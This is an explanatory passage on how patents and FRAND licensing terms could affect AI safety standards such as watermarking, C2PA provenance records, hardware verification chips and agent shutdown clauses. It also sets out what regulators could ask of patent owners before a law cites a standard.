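The leading FRAND judgments concern phones, wireless networks and video. Many AI safety standards instead cover how a company organises its work. EN 18286, for example, covers responsibilities, procedures and records. European law does not allow patents on business methods as such, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that implementing an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. Somebody might patent inventive software for keeping the records, but a company could comply using other software or a spreadsheet.

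Watermarking standards are more exposed to patents. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a picture, recording or text that shows that AI made it. The EU AI Act requires providers to mark such content so that machines can detect it, and a detector can find only the patterns it was built to find. If every developer has to use the same pattern so that one detector can read them all, a patent on that pattern becomes essential to the standard. The company Digimarc has been patenting digital watermarks since the 1990s, so the field already had many patents before image generators existed. But patents last about 20 years, so a committee could base a standard on older methods whose patents have expired.

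Provenance standards also need a common format. They define a signed record, attached to a picture or video, of where it came from and how people edited it. C2PA, a coalition whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the best-known standard. Each C2PA record is stored in an ISO/IEC standard container format, and may be embedded in an H.264 video. A free licence from every member of the coalition would not cover patents that outsiders hold on the container or video format. The cost of following a provenance standard therefore depends on the patent terms for the standard itself, the container and the video format.

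Patent fees could be highest for hardware-based verification. Researchers and governments are interested in chips that could prove to an inspector what a data centre is running without revealing the developer's code, for example to enforce a limit on training. The chip and the inspector's equipment would need a common protocol, and chipmakers are experienced at patenting such technology. A few large chipmakers could license their patents to each other cheaply while a new competitor had to pay all of them. The safety rule would then also protect the companies that already dominate the market.

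If a standard requires a test that catches 90% of unsafe responses, laboratories can compete to invent a cheaper one, but if it names one laboratory's patented test, every developer that follows the standard needs a license from that laboratory. However, the laboratory has to publish how the test works to get the patent, so outside experts can look for flaws in it.

### What a regulator should ask before citing a standard

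The best time to bargain is before a law names the standard, because the committee can still choose another method. Regulators should get written patent declarations then from everyone who took part in the drafting, and publish them. The declarations should name specific patents where possible, because a general statement that a company "may" own something essential does not help a start-up work out its costs.

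A clause may not need to specify a method. Clause 7 of the Agent Shutdown Standard could require an agent to stop within two seconds of a signal from its operator. Developers could then send the signal however they liked, and no patent on a particular way of sending it would be essential to the standard. But if an emergency service had to be able to stop agents from many developers, the agents would all need to recognise the same signal, so clause 7 would have to specify it.

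If developers cannot avoid using a patented method, the regulator should ask for a royalty-free licence that also covers free software. If the patent owner refuses, the regulator should not automatically settle for a much worse method. Suppose a patented watermark survives 95% of attempts to remove it, and the best royalty-free one survives 70%. Choosing the royalty-free one would save developers money but let far more deepfakes circulate unmarked. The government could instead buy a licence for everyone, or accept FRAND terms with a published maximum royalty.

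That maximum should cover all the essential patents together, since a limit on each owner would not prevent stacking. Each owner could tell the regulator privately what it would charge, which avoids the competition-law problem of rivals discussing prices in a committee. Announcing prices early also speeds up adoption. When the H.264 pool was forming, many companies waited to learn the rates before using the standard. A similar delay with a safety standard would leave people unprotected.

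A FRAND promise has to remain binding after the patent is sold. Unwired acquired its patents from Ericsson, and Conversant, the owner in a related case, acquired its patents from Nokia. A regulator should therefore require patent owners to bind any future buyer to the same terms.

Patent owners should also agree to let an arbitrator set the price in a dispute, and not to seek a ban until the arbitrator decides. Otherwise a company could face a law that requires a safety feature and a court order that forbids it. The UK Supreme Court thinks the possibility of a ban encourages users to negotiate, and without it a large developer might delay. Requiring the developer to pay the disputed fee into a separate account would deal with that while keeping the safety feature in use.

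None of these promises would bind an owner who took no part in writing the standard. The regulator can commission a patent search, but it will not find recent applications that patent offices have not yet published. The regulator also needs a quick way to suspend or replace a clause if an outsider with a valid patent demands an unreasonable price. As a last resort, many countries allow the government to license a patent without the owner's consent, in return for payment. A regulator should find out whether it has that power before it makes a patented method compulsory.
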